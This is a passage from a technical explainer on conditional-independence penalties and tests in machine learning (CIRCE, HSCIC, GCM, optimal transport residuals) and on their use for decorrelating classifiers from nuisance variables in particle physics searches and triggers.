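If conditional independence holds, the average of the product at any fixed label is the product of the two averages, which is zero because the residual averages to zero. For the converse, h may depend on Y, so we can choose an h that is zero outside any given narrow range of labels. The equation then implies that g(f(X)) has no covariance with any function of Z within that range.

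A more symmetrical version of Daudin's result subtracts the conditional average from both factors. The version above subtracts it only from the function of Z and Y. Because Z and Y are fixed data, a single regression before training can supply the residuals for every step. The score changes with every update of the network, so its conditional average would have to be re-estimated during training.

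A kernel on Z corresponds to a long list of features ψ(z), with k(z, z′) = ⟨ψ(z), ψ(z′)⟩. The kernel ridge regression estimates μ(y), the average of these features at label y, as a weighted sum of the features of M held-out examples. Pogodin and colleagues choose the regression's settings by leave-one-out validation, which can be computed quickly here with a formula.

During training, each minibatch of B examples with scores sᵢ, labels yᵢ and nuisance values zᵢ gives the estimate

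CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) · Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) · k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · ⟨ψ(zᵢ) − μ(yᵢ), ψ(zⱼ) − μ(yⱼ)⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The middle factor gives most weight to pairs with similar labels. The last factor is positive when both nuisance values deviate from what their labels predict in the same way. The penalty therefore grows when such pairs also have similar scores, and its gradient pushes those scores apart. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, the exact value of CIRCE is zero only under conditional independence.

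The estimation error shrinks at the rate

1/√B + 1/M^((β − 1)/(2(β + p))).

Here β, between 1 and 2, describes how smoothly the features of Z vary with the label, and p, between 0 and 1, describes how complex the kernel on Y is. In the best case, with β = 2 and p close to 0, the second term is 1/M^¼, so halving it takes sixteen times as many held-out examples. Each training step draws a new minibatch, so the first error tends to average out, but the regression error is the same at every step.

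Earlier kernel measures need more regressions than CIRCE. The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), which Quinzan and colleagues used to train their predictors, compares the joint distribution of the score and the nuisance Z at each label with the product of their separate distributions. It needs three regressions on Y: one for the pair, one for the score and one for Z. The first two involve the score, so they must be repeated at every training step using only the minibatch. In the image experiments of Pogodin and colleagues, a minibatch held 1,024 or 256 examples, while CIRCE's single regression used 5,898 or 1,267.

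### A linear example

In one of those experiments the network sees a picture of a shape and predicts its vertical position, Y. In the training pictures the horizontal position, Z, equals Y plus noise. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let Y have variance 1, let Z = Y + ξ, where ξ has variance 0.1, and let the shape appear at height Y + η, where η has variance 0.4. The predictor is

f = aZ + b(Y + η).

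Ordinary training gives a = 0.74 and b = 0.19, with a mean squared error of 0.07. The predictor relies mostly on the horizontal position because it is less noisy. If Z later has the same variance but no connection to Y, the error rises to 1.28, which is worse than always guessing the mean (1.0).

The regression of Z on Y predicts Z = Y, so the residual is ξ. Its covariance with the score is 0.1a, which is zero only if the predictor does not use the horizontal position. The best remaining predictor has b = 0.71 and an error of 0.29, whether or not Y and Z are linked. A penalty on the plain covariance between f and Z would instead require 1.1a + b = 0. The best such predictor has an error of 0.98 because it loses almost all the information about Y.

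A small error in the regression of Z on Y has a surprisingly large effect. With 1,000 held-out examples, the estimated slope is typically off by about 0.01, so the residual still contains a little of Y. The covariance then reaches zero when a is about a tenth of b in size, rather than when a is zero.

### Tests on simulated data and images

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters (2018) introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. GCM regresses both the score and Z on Y and computes the normalised covariance between the two sets of residuals.

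The simulated data had 8,000 training and 2,000 evaluation examples. The networks predicted a variable B, with a penalty for dependence between their predictions and Z given a common cause, Y. The simulations provide true counterfactuals, so the table can also show how much predictions vary when only Z changes.

| Penalty | Case 1: error | Case 1: variation with Z | Case 2: error | Case 2: variation with Z |
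|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.26 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties removed the dependence with almost the same increase in error, so these cases don't show which is best. The second case is also weak evidence that any of them works. Pogodin and colleagues scaled the data to unit variance, so an error of 1.17 is no better than that of a constant prediction, which would also be invariant.

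The methods began to differ when the variables had more dimensions. When Z had 2 to 20 dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC offered similar trade-offs between error and invariance, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. As Y went from 2 to 20 dimensions, HSCIC got steadily worse, and it failed completely at 20. This fits the explanation above, since one minibatch of 256 is very little data for a regression on a 20-dimensional label. CIRCE's regression also becomes harder as the label gains dimensions, but it can use more data.

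In the image experiments, the network could use what Pogodin and colleagues call a "cheat" variable, which was linked to the label in the training set but not in the test set. The first experiment used 589,824 training images from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and the same task as the linear example. GCM and CIRCE did about equally well at strong penalties, and both beat HSCIC.

In a second version, Z was pure noise, ξ, and the shape appeared at horizontal position Y + αξ², where α is a small constant. GCM's residual for Z is ξ, which has no linear correlation with ξ² when the noise is symmetric. GCM therefore barely penalises a network that predicts the label from the horizontal position. CIRCE, whose features of Z include nonlinear ones, had the lowest error on the test images, followed by HSCIC.

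The last task used 11,405 face photographs from the Extended Yale-B collection. The network estimated the camera's angle, and the nuisance was the direction of the light. CIRCE slightly outperformed HSCIC at the best penalty weight, and GCM was numerically unstable. Reusing the held-out examples for training made little difference on dSprites, so the extra regression need not reduce the amount of training data.

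### Optimal transport and the Gaussian case

*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) also replaces conditional independence with independence from a residual, but uses a different residual. This residual, Z_Y, is the variable closest to Z in mean squared distance among all variables independent of Y. Finding Z_Y is an optimal transport barycentre problem. The method then requires f(X) ⟂ Z_Y.

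For Gaussian variables the solution is the residual of an ordinary linear regression,

Z_Y = Z − (Cov(Z, Y)/Var(Y)) · (Y − E[Y]),

which in the example above is ξ. Bounos and colleagues prove that independence from Z_Y is then equivalent to independence from Z given Y. Training reduces to linear algebra. After rescaling the inputs to be uncorrelated with unit variance, they choose the unit vector of weights a that maximises

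(1 − λ)(a · C)²/Var(Y) − λ(a · D)²,

where C holds the inputs' covariances with Y, D holds their covariances with the standardised residual, and λ runs from 0 to 1. The answer is the leading eigenvector of a known matrix. At λ = 0 it is ordinary least squares, and as λ approaches 1 the weights become uncorrelated with the residual.

Their example has two inputs, X₁ = Z + noise and X₂ = Y − Z + noise. The sum X₁ + X₂ is Y plus noise, so it is independent of Z given Y, although each input on its own depends on Z. They compared their method with least squares and with anchor regression, an older method for robustness to shifts, on 2,377 pairs of training and target distributions. Their method had the lowest target error in 42.9 per cent of pairs, least squares in 37.9 per cent and anchor regression in 19.2 per cent. They tuned both penalised methods on the target error itself, which a real user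 couldn't do. Even so, in more than a third of the pairs neither improved on least squares, mostly where the training and target distributions were similar.

Outside the Gaussian case, independence from Z_Y is a weaker requirement than independence from Z given Y. Suppose a coin flip sets Z to +1 or −1 independently of Y, and the score equals Z when Y is positive and −Z when Y is negative, each half of the time. Y has no influence on Z, so Z_Y is just Z, and the score is independent of it overall. But once we know Y, the score determines Z exactly. CIRCE detects this dependence because it weights pairs by the similarity of their labels. Bounos and colleagues leave general distributions and nonlinear predictors to a companion paper.

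### No test works for every continuous distribution

After training, one would like to test whether the score is independent of Z given Y. Shah and Peters proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. If a test's false-positive rate is at most α for every continuous distribution that has the conditional independence, then its probability of detecting any given violation is also at most α, at any sample size. A valid test at the 5 per cent level therefore detects a violation no more often than a procedure that ignores the data and reports a dependence 5 per cent of the time.

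The proof hides the score in the label's later digits. Suppose an example has label 0.4271 and score 0.83, and the score depends on Z given the label. Write the score's digits after the label's, giving a new label of 0.427183. The fifth and sixth digits now determine the score, so in the altered data the score is independent of Z given the label. No label has changed by as much as 0.0001, and hiding the score further along would make the change as small as we like. A test that usually detects the dependence in the original data will usually also report dependence in the altered data, where that is a false positive. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous. To cover tests that are sensitive to tiny changes, it considers many places to hide the score and shows that the test fails for at least one of them.

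Violations of conditional independence can be hard to detect even when they are not close to independence. For bounded variables, Shah and Peters show that some hard-to-detect dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event.

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem assumes. For each conditionally independent distribution, their false-positive rate eventually falls to α, but the sample size this takes may have no upper bound across distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that no test with this weaker guarantee can detect every dependence. For every such test, there are dependent distributions, even very smooth ones, on which the detection rate stays arbitrarily close to α at every sample size. Two earlier published arguments had implied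 that a test of this kind could detect every dependence given enough data, but both contained errors.

Sutherland also gives a positive result. Let Δ be a measure of conditional dependence between 0 and 1, and δ a threshold chosen in advance. There is a test that, in large samples, reports a dependence with probability

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the test detects a dependence of 0.02 in 24 per cent of samples and a dependence of 0.1 or more almost always. It therefore has some power against every violation, but no sample size guarantees its false-positive rate for all distributions at once.

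When the label Y is continuous, testing whether a trained model's score is independent of the nuisance given Y requires an assumption about how the data vary with Y. Valid and powerful tests exist if the joint distribution of score and nuisance changes slowly with Y. This assumption is reasonable when Y is the angle of a photograph, for example, since the distribution should differ little between 20.1 and 20.2 degrees. A label with a few discrete values needs no such assumption, because one can test within each value.

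When a simulator draws the nuisance variable Z from a known distribution given the label Y, one can draw a new Z for every example from that distribution, measure the dependence between the score and Z again, and repeat this many times. If the score is independent of Z given Y, the original measurement should look like the repeated ones.

A penalty doesn't have to be a valid statistical test. A false alarm during training lowers accuracy somewhat, and a missed dependence leaves the model partly reliant on Z. Both mistakes increase the error on data where the link between Y and Z has changed, which Pogodin and colleagues used to evaluate their image models. Without such data, a low penalty value isn't enough to show that a model doesn't rely on Z.

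### Why tests fail on ordinary data

Tests of conditional independence often fail in practice, even though few real labels have a score hidden in their late digits. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025), whose authors include most of CIRCE's developers, traces these failures to the regressions that estimate conditional averages. The paper studies the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), which removes the label's influence from both the score and Z and measures the dependence that remains. It shows that with the true conditional averages, the test would be valid at any sample size and would detect every violation given enough data.

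Estimated averages are never exact. *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?*, an online explanation of the same work, derives the consequence for the simplest kernels. Suppose that at label y the regression for the score is off by d₁(y) and the regression for Z by d₂(y). The average product of the two residuals at that label is then

true conditional covariance + d₁(y) · d₂(y),

so two regressions that err at the same labels create an apparent dependence.

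If both errors are 0.1 everywhere and the residuals have unit variance, the spurious covariance is 0.01. With 100 test examples its standard error is 0.1, so the covariance is too small to detect. With 160,000 examples the standard error is 0.0025, so the covariance is four standard errors from zero and the test strongly rejects independence. A larger test set therefore makes a false alarm more likely unless the regressions also improve. For GCM, Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. In this example the product is 0.0001, so false alarms become a problem at around 10,000 examples.

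CIRCE is more exposed to this problem because it doesn't remove the label's influence from the score. An error in its one regression correlates directly with a score that tracks Y, as the slope error did in the linear example, instead of being multiplied by a second small error. He and colleagues accordingly describe CIRCE as useful for training but generally much worse as a test.

KCI can also miss dependence if the bandwidth of its kernel on the label is too small or too large. Suppose that Y is standard normal and that the covariance between score and nuisance at label y is sin(y). This covariance has opposite values at y and −y, so it averages to zero and GCM cannot detect it. KCI can, with a suitable bandwidth. By the formula of He and colleagues, the exact KCI value (with unit-variance residuals) is 0.10 for a bandwidth of 1, but 0.02 for a bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.004 for a bandwidth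 of 10.

They propose choosing the bandwidth that gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio on separate data. This makes the test more sensitive to real dependence, but also to regression errors, which vary smoothly with the label as real dependence does. In simulations with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the actual rate rose sharply at some bandwidths when the regressions were trained on 200 examples, but stayed under control with 1,000. In another simulation, with several conditioning variables, the false-positive rate was 21 per cent when the regressions and the dependence involved the same variables and 10 per cent when they involved different ones. The test missed real dependence in 0 per cent of runs in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

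Newer tests try to improve the regressions. KCI and related tests use kernel ridge regression, which is slow to tune and unreliable without tuning. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, allow any regression method that can predict kernel features. In their simulations, a version using decision trees often controlled false positives better than existing tests, with similar or greater power. They leave out the kernel on the conditioning variable because it can inflate false positives, so their test misses any dependence that averages to zero over the labels for every function of the score and every function of Z, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

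Miyazaki and Uematsu (2025), in *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure*, keep that kernel and simplify the regressions instead. They find the few features that capture most of the variation in each variable and predict each feature separately, for example with random forests or neural networks. Using fewer features makes false positives easier to control but can reduce power. Both papers guarantee the false-positive rate only for distributions on which the regressions are accurate enough, a restriction that is unavoidable because of Shah and Peters' theorem.

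## How much independence to demand

In many problems, as in the Gaussian example, no predictor is both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. How much accuracy to give up for independence then depends on the data and on what the predictor is for.

### The frontier between accuracy and independence

Each possible predictor can be plotted as a point, with its dependence on Z on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The upper edge of these points is the frontier, the best accuracy available at each level of dependence. Any predictor below it is a poor choice, because another is more accurate and depends no more on Z.

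Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, located the two ends of the frontier for a binary label and a binary Z. Write R for the score or representation. They measure accuracy by the information R carries about the label and dependence by the information it carries about Z, and they assume that the inputs determine both Y and Z. If R is independent of Z, it carries at most

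H(Y) − Δ · H(Z)

about the label, where Δ is the difference between the label's frequencies in the two groups. If R keeps everything about the label, it carries at least I(Y; Z) about the nuisance.

The earlier example of two equal groups, with label frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7, shows where the first limit comes from. Here H(Y) and H(Z) are both 1 bit and Δ is 0.4, so the limit is 0.6 bits. A representation with three values reaches it:

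| Value of R | Share of each group | Label in group 0 | Label in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| b | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| c | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Each value is equally common in both groups, so R carries no information about Z. But the 40 per cent of examples with value c are equally likely to have either label, so R loses 1 bit about the label for each of them. A guess on those examples is wrong half the time, which makes the overall error 20 per cent, exactly the minimum derived earlier. At the other end of the frontier, a predictor that outputs the label itself carries 0.12 bits of information about Z.

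Zhao and colleagues also show that a coin flip can reach every point on the line between two achievable points. For each example, the coin decides which of two representations to use, and the output records the result of the flip. This gives a simple check on a trained model. R is suboptimal if

I(R; Z) / I(Y; Z) + H(Y | R) / (Δ · H(Z)) > 1.

Suppose R carries 0.06 bits about Z and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the label. The sum is about 1.25, so R is suboptimal. A coin flip between the two ends of the frontier would leave only 0.2 bits of uncertainty with the same dependence on Z. A sum below 1 doesn't show that R is optimal, because the true frontier may lie above the line.

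For a continuous label and a continuous nuisance, Zhao and colleagues derive a bound that is exact when the features are Gaussian. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and Z, and let α be the share of Z's variance that R can predict. After some rearrangement, their formula says that R can predict at most a share

(√((1 − α)(1 − ρ²)) + |ρ|√α)²

of the variance of Y. The table gives this share for a correlation of 0.6.

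| Share of Z's variance that R predicts | Largest share of Y's variance that R can predict |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% |

Removing all the dependence loses 36 percentage points, but a predictor that keeps 1 per cent of Z's variance recovers 9 of them. The √α term makes the curve vertical at α = 0, so the steepest drop comes in the last step to full independence.

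Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, finds a similar shape for independence within each class. Xu proves that the frontier is concave if predictors may be randomized, so each equal reduction in dependence lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. If a predictor on the frontier broke this rule, choosing at random between its neighbours on either side would do better. In Xu's experiment on 45,000 bank records, the models kept nearly all their accuracy until the dependence was very small, and then lost it quickly.

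A perfect predictor satisfies conditional independence, so requiring it can reduce accuracy only when the inputs don't fully determine the label. Xu shows that if X is independent of Z given the label, and every label occurs with every value of Z, then the best predictor that satisfies conditional independence is exactly as accurate as the best one that ignores Z. Under these assumptions, if a predictor's output has the same distribution at every Z within each class, we can replace the true Z with any fixed value without changing that distribution. This gives an equally accurate predictor that ignores Z, so any predictor that is more accurate than the best one that ignores Z must violate conditional independence.

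Trained models may fall well short of the frontier. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, compute the frontier for a binary Z without training any representation. Only the probability of each label given an input matters for accuracy, so they merge inputs from the same group that have the same probabilities. With a binary label, each group reduces to a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. They also prove that each value of an optimal representation needs to come from at most one merged point in each group, much as the value c above joins the zeros of one group to the ones of the other. This leaves a small optimisation problem over pairs of points, which is a linear program at full independence.

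On standard benchmarks, a recent method with a guaranteed bound on dependence did worse than this computed frontier, and two widely used fair classifiers did much worse. Some of the accuracy lost under a penalty may therefore be due to imperfect training. The computed frontier is itself inexact, because it relies on an ordinary classifier to estimate the label probabilities.

### What the penalty weight decides

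Where the frontier is smooth, minimising L_pred + λD gives the point where removing one more unit of dependence would raise the prediction loss by λ units, so the value of λ depends on the units of D. Kasieczka and Shih scanned weights up to 600 for the squared distance correlation, while other studies found the best results at 10 with an adversary and at 0.8 with the unsquared distance correlation. A good weight for one penalty or data set is therefore a poor guide to the weight for another.

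A weight can also skip parts of the frontier. Suppose that only three predictors are possible:

| Predictor | Dependence | Prediction loss | Total at λ = 0.9 | Total at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The accurate predictor has the lowest total when λ is below 1, and the independent one does when λ is above 1. No value of λ selects the intermediate predictor, so a small change in λ around 1 switches the result between the other two. Choosing between those two by coin flip would give a dependence of 0.1 and a loss of 0.50, which is better than the intermediate predictor.

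The alternative is to set a limit ε on the dependence and minimise the loss subject to it. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe both forms and note that any solution to the weighted problem also solves the constrained one for some ε. In the table, a limit of 0.1 selects the intermediate predictor, which no weight selects. Sadeghi and colleagues solve a version of the weighted problem exactly for representations built from kernels, assuming that low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normal. An exact solution makes it possible to trace the whole trade-off without the risk of gradient descent getting stuck.

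The constrained form is closer to how physicists describe their aim. Kasieczka and Shih say the goal is often the most accurate classifier that is also decorrelated from a chosen variable. But the mathematics does not determine λ or ε. Louppe and colleagues left open how best to move along the frontier in general, and chose λ for their particle search by its effect on that search.

### The pileup experiment

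A search aims to detect a signal if there is one, so the natural goal is the expected significance of a discovery. The earlier formula, S/√(B + σ²), is an approximation to the approximate median significance (AMS). Coadou (2022), in *Boosted decision trees*, gives the full version,

AMS = √( 2[(s + b) ln((s + b)/b₀) − (s + b) + b₀] + (b − b₀)²/σ² ).

Here s and b are the expected numbers of signal and background events that pass the cut, and σ is the uncertainty on b. b₀ is the amount of background that would best explain a count of s + b if there were no signal. The AMS is large when even b₀ is far from the count, the estimate b, or both. For the two classifiers compared in the first section, the simple formula gave 2.24 and 3.16, and the AMS gives 2.19 and 3.10.

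Louppe and colleagues used the AMS to choose λ for a classifier that separates W jets from ordinary jets, with pileup as the nuisance. They chose an extreme case, with either no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions. The classifier and the adversary each had three hidden layers of 64 units, and the adversary received the scores of background events only. They trained on 150,000 events, starting from a classifier already trained without the adversary. They tested on 5 million other events, weighted to represent 1,000 background and 100 signal events before any cut. For each λ they computed the AMS at every threshold on the score and averaged the results over five runs.

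Without an adversary, the AMS peaked at about 7, whether the classifier was trained on both kinds of event or only on those without pileup. With the adversary, the peak rose to about 7.8 at λ = 10, but it fell again at λ = 500 because the classifier lost too much accuracy. If counting noise were the only uncertainty, the rise to 7.8 would equal the gain from about a quarter more data, since significance grows with the square root of the number of events.

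The best λ depends on the σ in the formula, and thus on how an analysis estimates its background. An analysis with a well-measured background gains less from independence and should use a smaller λ.

### Flatness loss

Particle physicists were already trading accuracy for uniform selection before adversarial training. Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014), in *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, introduced a penalty for boosted decision trees, which they called flatness loss. It divides the events into bins of the nuisance variable and compares the distribution of scores in each bin with the overall one:

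L_flat = Σ_b w_b ∫ |F_b(s) − F(s)|² ds.

F_b(s) is the fraction of events in bin b that score below s, F(s) is the same fraction for all events, and w_b is the share of events in bin b. If the F_b curves are all the same, any threshold keeps the same fraction of events in every bin. The simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the largest gap between two curves, was rejected because its gradient is zero for all events that score above the gap.

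The full loss is L_flat + α L_class, where L_class is the classification loss. Increasing α therefore reduces independence, the opposite of the effect of increasing λ. Rogozhnikov and colleagues leave the choice of α to the analyst, who can define a metric that combines signal efficiency, background rejection and uniformity.

The main test used simulated decays of the D_s meson into three pions. Physicists study such decays on a two-dimensional map of the pions' combined masses. The edges of the map are the most informative but also have the most background, so an ordinary classifier kept too few signal events near the corners. With α = 0.02, the fraction of signal kept was statistically consistent with being uniform across the map, and the classifier lost little overall accuracy. The independence had to hold among signal events here because the measurement concerned the signal's distribution.

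A second test trained on background events from a narrow mass range next to the signal. Ordinary boosting learned to reject this mass range, so it let through about three times as much background under the signal peak as expected from the training region. The flatness loss removed most of this effect, but it does not guarantee that a score will stay independent of mass outside the training range.

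### Allowing smooth dependence

A bump hunt, the search for a narrow peak on a smooth slope, doesn't need a score that is fully independent of mass. Suppose a cut on the score keeps 14 per cent of the background jets at the light end of the mass range and 6 per cent at the heavy end, with the fraction falling linearly in between. The score depends on mass, but the surviving spectrum is the original smooth spectrum multiplied by a straight line, so a curve fitted to the sidebands can follow it.

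Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition*, built a penalty on this argument and called it MoDe. It first rescales the mass to a variable x between −1 and 1 and divides it into bins. At each threshold s, it then treats the fraction of background jets below s as a function of mass, F(s | x), and expands it in Legendre polynomials, the first three of which are

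P₀ = 1, P₁ = x, P₂ = ½(3x² − 1).

The coefficient of each polynomial is

c_l(s) = (2l + 1)/2 · ∫ P_l(x) F(s | x) dx,

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. So c₀ is the average of F over the mass range, c₁ is its linear slope, and c₂ measures its curvature. Adding up the terms to a chosen order ℓ gives F^ℓ, the part of the mass dependence that the analyst allows. The penalty is what remains:

L_MoDe = Σ_m ∫ |F_m(s) − F_m^ℓ(s)|² ds,

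where the sum runs over mass bins m. With ℓ = 0 the penalty demands independence, with ℓ = 1 it permits a straight line, and with ℓ = 2 it permits a quadratic curve. The table shows its size at one threshold for three made-up classifiers, with five equal mass bins.

| Background kept in each mass bin | Penalty at ℓ = 0 (squared percentage points) | Penalty at ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
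| 14%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6% | 40 | about 0 |
| 8%, 8%, 18%, 8%, 8% | 80 | 80 |

At ℓ = 1, the penalty is almost zero for the sloping classifier but as large as before for the one that creates a false peak.

Two further settings limit the dependence. One caps the size of the linear slope, which helps when the signal's mass is unknown and the search should work about equally well at all masses. The other keeps the quadratic curve monotonic, since a quadratic that rises and then falls would create a broad hump. The derivative of the allowed curve is c₁ + 3c₂x, which can't change sign between −1 and 1 if 3|c₂| ≤ |c₁|, so the method limits |c₂| to at most |c₁|/3.

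At ℓ = 0, MoDe equals the flatness loss when all bins have the same width and the same number of events. Otherwise they differ, because the flatness loss weights each bin in proportion to its number of events, while MoDe weights sparse and crowded bins equally. Kitouni and colleagues report that MoDe works better when the background is very uneven.

### Two backgrounds that pull in opposite directions

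Kitouni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of full independence with a simulated signal and two backgrounds. The feature x₁ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for every class. Its mean is 1 for the signal, 0 for the first background and −4 for the second, so the first background is hard to reject and the second is easy. The first background is common at low masses and becomes linearly rarer as mass rises, while the second starts rare and becomes linearly more common. The feature x₂ depends only on mass and peaks at a mass of 0.2, where half the signal is concentrated.

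An ordinary classifier uses x₂ to find masses near 0.2 and produces a large false peak, but one that uses only x₁ produces none. A cut at x₁ > 1 keeps half the signal, 16 per cent of the first background and almost none of the second. If the two backgrounds are equally common overall, the fraction of background accepted falls linearly from 16 per cent at the lowest mass to almost zero at the highest, and averages 8 per cent.

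Full independence would rule out that slope. A classifier based on x₁ would have to accept both backgrounds at the same rate, and it can't accept less than 16 per cent of the first without losing more signal. It would therefore also have to accept 16 per cent of the second background's events, even though it can recognise them almost perfectly, and the total background would double.

In experiments by Kitouni and colleagues, MoDe at ℓ = 0 removed the dependence on mass but performed far worse than the best possible classifier. At ℓ = 1 it matched the classifier that used only x₁, and at ℓ = 2 it found the same straight line, although it could have used a curve. When they changed x₂ so that the best dependence was no longer linear, ℓ = 2 did better than ℓ = 1, and requiring the curve to be monotonic slightly reduced accuracy.

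Kitouni and colleagues designed this example to favour a linear dependence, so their test on W jets, which used the same simulated jets as Kasieczka and Shih's comparison, is better evidence of realistic gains. Because a classifier with a deliberate slope would fail a test of independence, they measured the harm to the search directly. They fitted a smooth curve to background jets that had passed the cut, and calculated how much signal the fit produced when none was present.

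With distance correlation or MoDe at ℓ = 0, this false signal was negligible while the background rejection R50 was below about 9, which corresponded to a 1/JSD of about 1,000. Greater independence was possible but did not improve the search. MoDe with ℓ = 1 or ℓ = 2 stayed unbiased at higher rejection. Kitouni and colleagues estimate that using these versions would make a search about 5 per cent more sensitive than using an adversary, and 10 to 20 per cent more sensitive than using the other decorrelation methods. They caution that the gain depends strongly on the width of the mass range and on whether the signal's mass is known.

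A slope has one drawback: the common cross-check that uses rejected jets as a template for accepted ones then needs a correction.

### Particle lifetime in the LHCb trigger

At the LHCb experiment, lifetime is a nuisance over only part of its range. LHCb studies b-hadrons, which are hadrons that contain a b quark. Its trigger, the software that decides in real time which collisions to keep, includes neural networks that look for b-hadron decays. A b-hadron lives for about a picosecond and typically travels about a centimetre before it decays, so its decay products come from a point away from the collision. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks came to depend on lifetime in an unwanted way.

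A trigger's dependence on lifetime is useful at short lifetimes. Most particles come straight from the collision, and the trigger can reject them only by requiring some distance between the collision and the decay. Its efficiency, the fraction of b-hadrons it keeps, therefore has to rise steeply with lifetime at first. At long lifetimes the efficiency should be flat, because many analyses measure how the number of decays changes with time. A trigger that loses long-lived particles distorts that measurement and leaves few of those particles to study.

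The efficiency varies with lifetime because the average number of visible collisions per crossing of the proton bunches has risen from 1.1 to 5.3. The software sometimes combines tracks from different collisions into one candidate, which then appears to have travelled a long way. True decays become exponentially rarer with time, so these false candidates dominate at long lifetimes, and the networks learn to give long-lived candidates lower scores. The networks don't receive the lifetime as an input, but they receive closely related quantities, such as how far each track passes from the collision point.

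Albrecht and colleagues trained networks for two-track and three-track candidates, with either distance correlation or MoDe as the penalty. They used MoDe at ℓ = 2 with the monotonic constraint. A monotonic quadratic can be steep at one end of its range and level at the other, which roughly matches the efficiency they wanted. Distance correlation penalises both the steep rise at short lifetimes and the fall at long ones.

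They set the thresholds so that every network produced the same volume of output, and measured the efficiency on simulated decays of a B⁰ meson into a D meson and a pion. They then fitted a straight line to the efficiency at lifetimes above 4 picoseconds. A slope of −10 per nanosecond means the efficiency drops by one percentage point per picosecond.

| Penalty | Two-body slope (per nanosecond) | Three-body slope (per nanosecond) |
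|---|---|---|
| None | −24.9 ± 4.2 | −22.2 ± 2.8 |
| Distance correlation (λ = 0.8) | −12.9 ± 4.7 | −8.8 ± 1.2 |
| MoDe (λ = 0.2) | −11.2 ± 1.6 | −6.6 ± 5.5 |

Both penalties reduce the slope by about half or more. For three-body candidates, the improvement is over four times its standard error with distance correlation and about two and a half times with MoDe. For two-body candidates, it is about twice its standard error with distance correlation and about three times with MoDe.

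The slopes don't show which penalty is better. They differ by 1.7 for two-body candidates and 2.2 for three-body ones, with standard errors of about 5 and 5.6 if the slopes' errors are independent. The true uncertainty on these differences may be smaller, because all the networks processed the same simulated events and some of the random variation probably cancels. Albrecht and colleagues describe the three-body slope with MoDe as almost consistent with zero, but this is largely because its error is large. The two-body slope with MoDe has a small error and is seven standard errors from zero.

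The case for MoDe rests more on the efficiency itself. With distance correlation, the curve became flatter partly because the trigger kept fewer particles at intermediate lifetimes. With MoDe, it kept about as many of those as it did without a penalty, and more of the long-lived ones. On the fitted lines for three-body candidates, the efficiency at 4 picoseconds is 65 per cent without a penalty, 62 per cent with distance correlation and 64 per cent with MoDe. At 8 picoseconds, the figures are 56, 58 and 62 per cent, in the same order.

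Albrecht and colleagues used the networks' precision, recall and area under the curve to find the strongest penalty weights that did little damage to classification. For three-body candidates with MoDe, precision was best at λ = 0.1, but they judged that too weak to remove much dependence and used 0.2. The table therefore compares one setting of each method. Comparing the slope and efficiency at every weight would show whether MoDe has the better trade-off overall or its weight was just better chosen.

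## Searches for new particles

Most comparisons of decorrelation methods use only simulated events. Physicists publishing a search must also show that their background estimate holds in real collisions. In some searches, they get the independence they need without a training penalty.

### Decorrelating a tagger through its training data

The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has made jet taggers independent of mass in two ways. Its older tagger, DeepAK8-MD ("mass-decorrelated"), is a convolutional network trained against an adversary. Its newer tagger, ParT, described in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, has no term in its loss for dependence on mass. Both can identify a Higgs boson that decays to two W bosons and then to four quarks inside one wide jet.

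ParT's independence comes from its training sample. CMS simulated Higgs-like and top-like particles with masses spread from 15 to 250 GeV. It also used a form of planing, drawing the training jets so that every class had a flat distribution in mass and in the logarithm of transverse momentum.

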